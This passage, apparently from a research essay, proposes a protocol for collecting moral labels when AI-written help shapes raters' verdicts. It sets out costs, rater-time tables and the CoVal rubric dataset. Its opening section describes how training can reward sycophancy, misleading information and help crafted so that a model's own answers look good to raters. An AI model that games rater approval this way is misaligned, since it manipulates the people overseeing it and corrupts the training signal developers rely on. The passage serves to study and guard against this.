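The calculation treats the 40% as fixed, but training could increase it. Jain and colleagues point out that when people can't reliably evaluate an AI's output, their feedback risks rewarding behaviour that looks good but isn't, such as giving misleading information or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to select replies for persuasiveness, the selected replies were also slightly less accurate.

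If the same model writes both an answer and the help that raters read before judging it, it can get approval through either one, so training can reward help that makes the answer look good. Suppose such help moves raters 80% of the way instead of 40%. In the toy calculation, the raters and the model then settle at about 6.7 instead of 2.5, and the developer would see approval rise as this happened.

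These findings come from factual questions, political persuasion and ordinary chatbot feedback. None of the studies above trained a model repeatedly on assisted moral verdicts, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But the mechanism only requires raters to approve of some answers for the wrong reasons, which they already do with factual questions.

### A labelling protocol and what it costs

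The evidence suggests five precautions. The first is to store more than the final label. A record of Mara's verdict would include her coin flip, her later choice of B, her one-sentence explanation of each, the text she read, and the name and version of the model that wrote it. If B's 20% survival figure turns out to be wrong, the developer can identify every label that may have depended on it. Raters need time to write explanations, and the experiments on recommendations and reflection suggest treating these explanations with caution.

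Second, the model that assists the raters should not be the model in training or an earlier version of it, and ideally it should come from a different company. The developer may then have to use a weaker model or pay a competitor for a comparable one.

Third, the developer should repeat the process with help from a different model on a random sample of cases. Fourth, it should keep recruiting raters who have never read the models' help to judge the same sample. These raters judge each case twice, with an irrelevant text in between. The developer can use their verdicts to estimate how often raters change their minds without help, and to detect the drift that the toy calculation describes.

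To estimate roughly how much rater time this takes, suppose 1,000 cases need ten raters each. Suppose also that each rater takes one minute to give an unaided verdict, three minutes to read the help and judge again, and half a minute to write each reason.

| | Hours of rating |
|---|---|
| Unaided verdicts only | 167 |
| Unaided and assisted verdicts | 667 |
| Reasons for both verdicts | 167 |
| Second supplying model, 100 cases | 83 |
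| Unaided group, 100 cases | 83 |
| Total with all precautions | 1,000 |

At the $12 an hour that Park and colleagues paid, the cost rises from about $2,000 to $12,000. Most of the increase comes from providing the help itself, and the safeguards against influence from the model that supplies it add comparatively little.

The fifth precaution, flagging cases with a large model-specific shift, takes the most time. Suppose the developer flags any case where this shift is at least 15 points, and that 30% of raters switch for reasons unrelated to the model, half in each direction. With ten raters per model, about three in ten cases would be flagged by chance alone. With 100 raters per model, this would hardly ever happen, but checking 100 cases would take about 1,700 hours. Pooling similar cases is more practical. For example, the developer could pool 20 cases in which a younger, stable patient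 competes with an older, urgent one. With ten raters per model on each case, the model-specific shift for the group would have a margin of error of about 5 points, if the verdicts are independent.

Developers shouldn't automatically drop flagged cases from the training data. The cases where different models shift raters' verdicts differently probably include many of the difficult ones, and a model trained only on the rest would learn little about them. If raters have seen both models' facts and their verdicts still depend on which model's facts they saw first, the developer can record the split in verdicts or mark the case as undecided instead of forcing a choice.

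The developer also needs labels for testing. Schroeder and colleagues' results are a clear reason not to score a model on labels it helped produce. Unaided verdicts avoid this problem, but they may penalize a model for using information the raters lacked. A better test set would use verdicts that raters gave after seeing facts from people or an unrelated model.

### Storing reasons instead of verdicts

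For CoVal, the OpenAI dataset from January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues turned participants' criteria into rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer to a particular prompt should do or avoid. The full version has 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each, and keeps criteria that conflict. For example, on a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted the relevant Islamic context. The shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, so it tends to reflect the dominant views.

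A rubric is easier to revise than a verdict. If a developer decides that one criterion is inappropriate, it can remove that criterion and recalculate the scores. If it has stored only a preference for one answer, it can't tell which part to change. A kidney dataset would also be easier to revise if it recorded whether raters chose B for urgency or for waiting time.

CoVal participants ranked the answers to each prompt before seeing its ready-made criteria, and did not rank them again afterwards. CoVal therefore contains unaided verdicts with reasons, but no assisted verdicts to compare them with. The criteria might have influenced how participants approached later prompts.

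Hitzig and colleagues also used language models to discard unclear criteria and to merge similar ones for the shorter version. People reviewed the models' work, and the researchers released the full version so that others could check it. They warn that a model trained to maximize rubric scores might produce wordy, checklist-style answers that satisfy the criteria only superficially. They recommend CoVal mainly for diagnosis and research, including controlled training experiments.

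Several parts of the protocol are already in documented use, but in different projects and mostly outside moral labelling.

| Precaution | Where researchers have used it | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Store both verdicts and the reasons | Hitzig and colleagues store rankings and criteria; Park and colleagues count changed ratings | Storing both moral verdicts with a reason for each |
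| Keep the supplying model separate | Park and colleagues keep the assisting model fixed | Choosing a supplier unrelated to the model in training |
| Swap models on a sample | Schroeder and colleagues, for topic tags | Doing this while collecting moral labels |
| Keep an unaided group | Jain and colleagues and Schroeder and colleagues, in experiments | Maintaining one through repeated rounds of training |
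| Flag large model-specific shifts | None of these projects | The whole step |

A developer could try the untested parts in a small pilot before paying for a full dataset. The pilot could use 100 kidney cases and three groups of raters, two aided by different models and one unaided. With ten raters per case in each group, it would take about 250 hours on the same assumptions, or $3,000 at Park and colleagues' rate.
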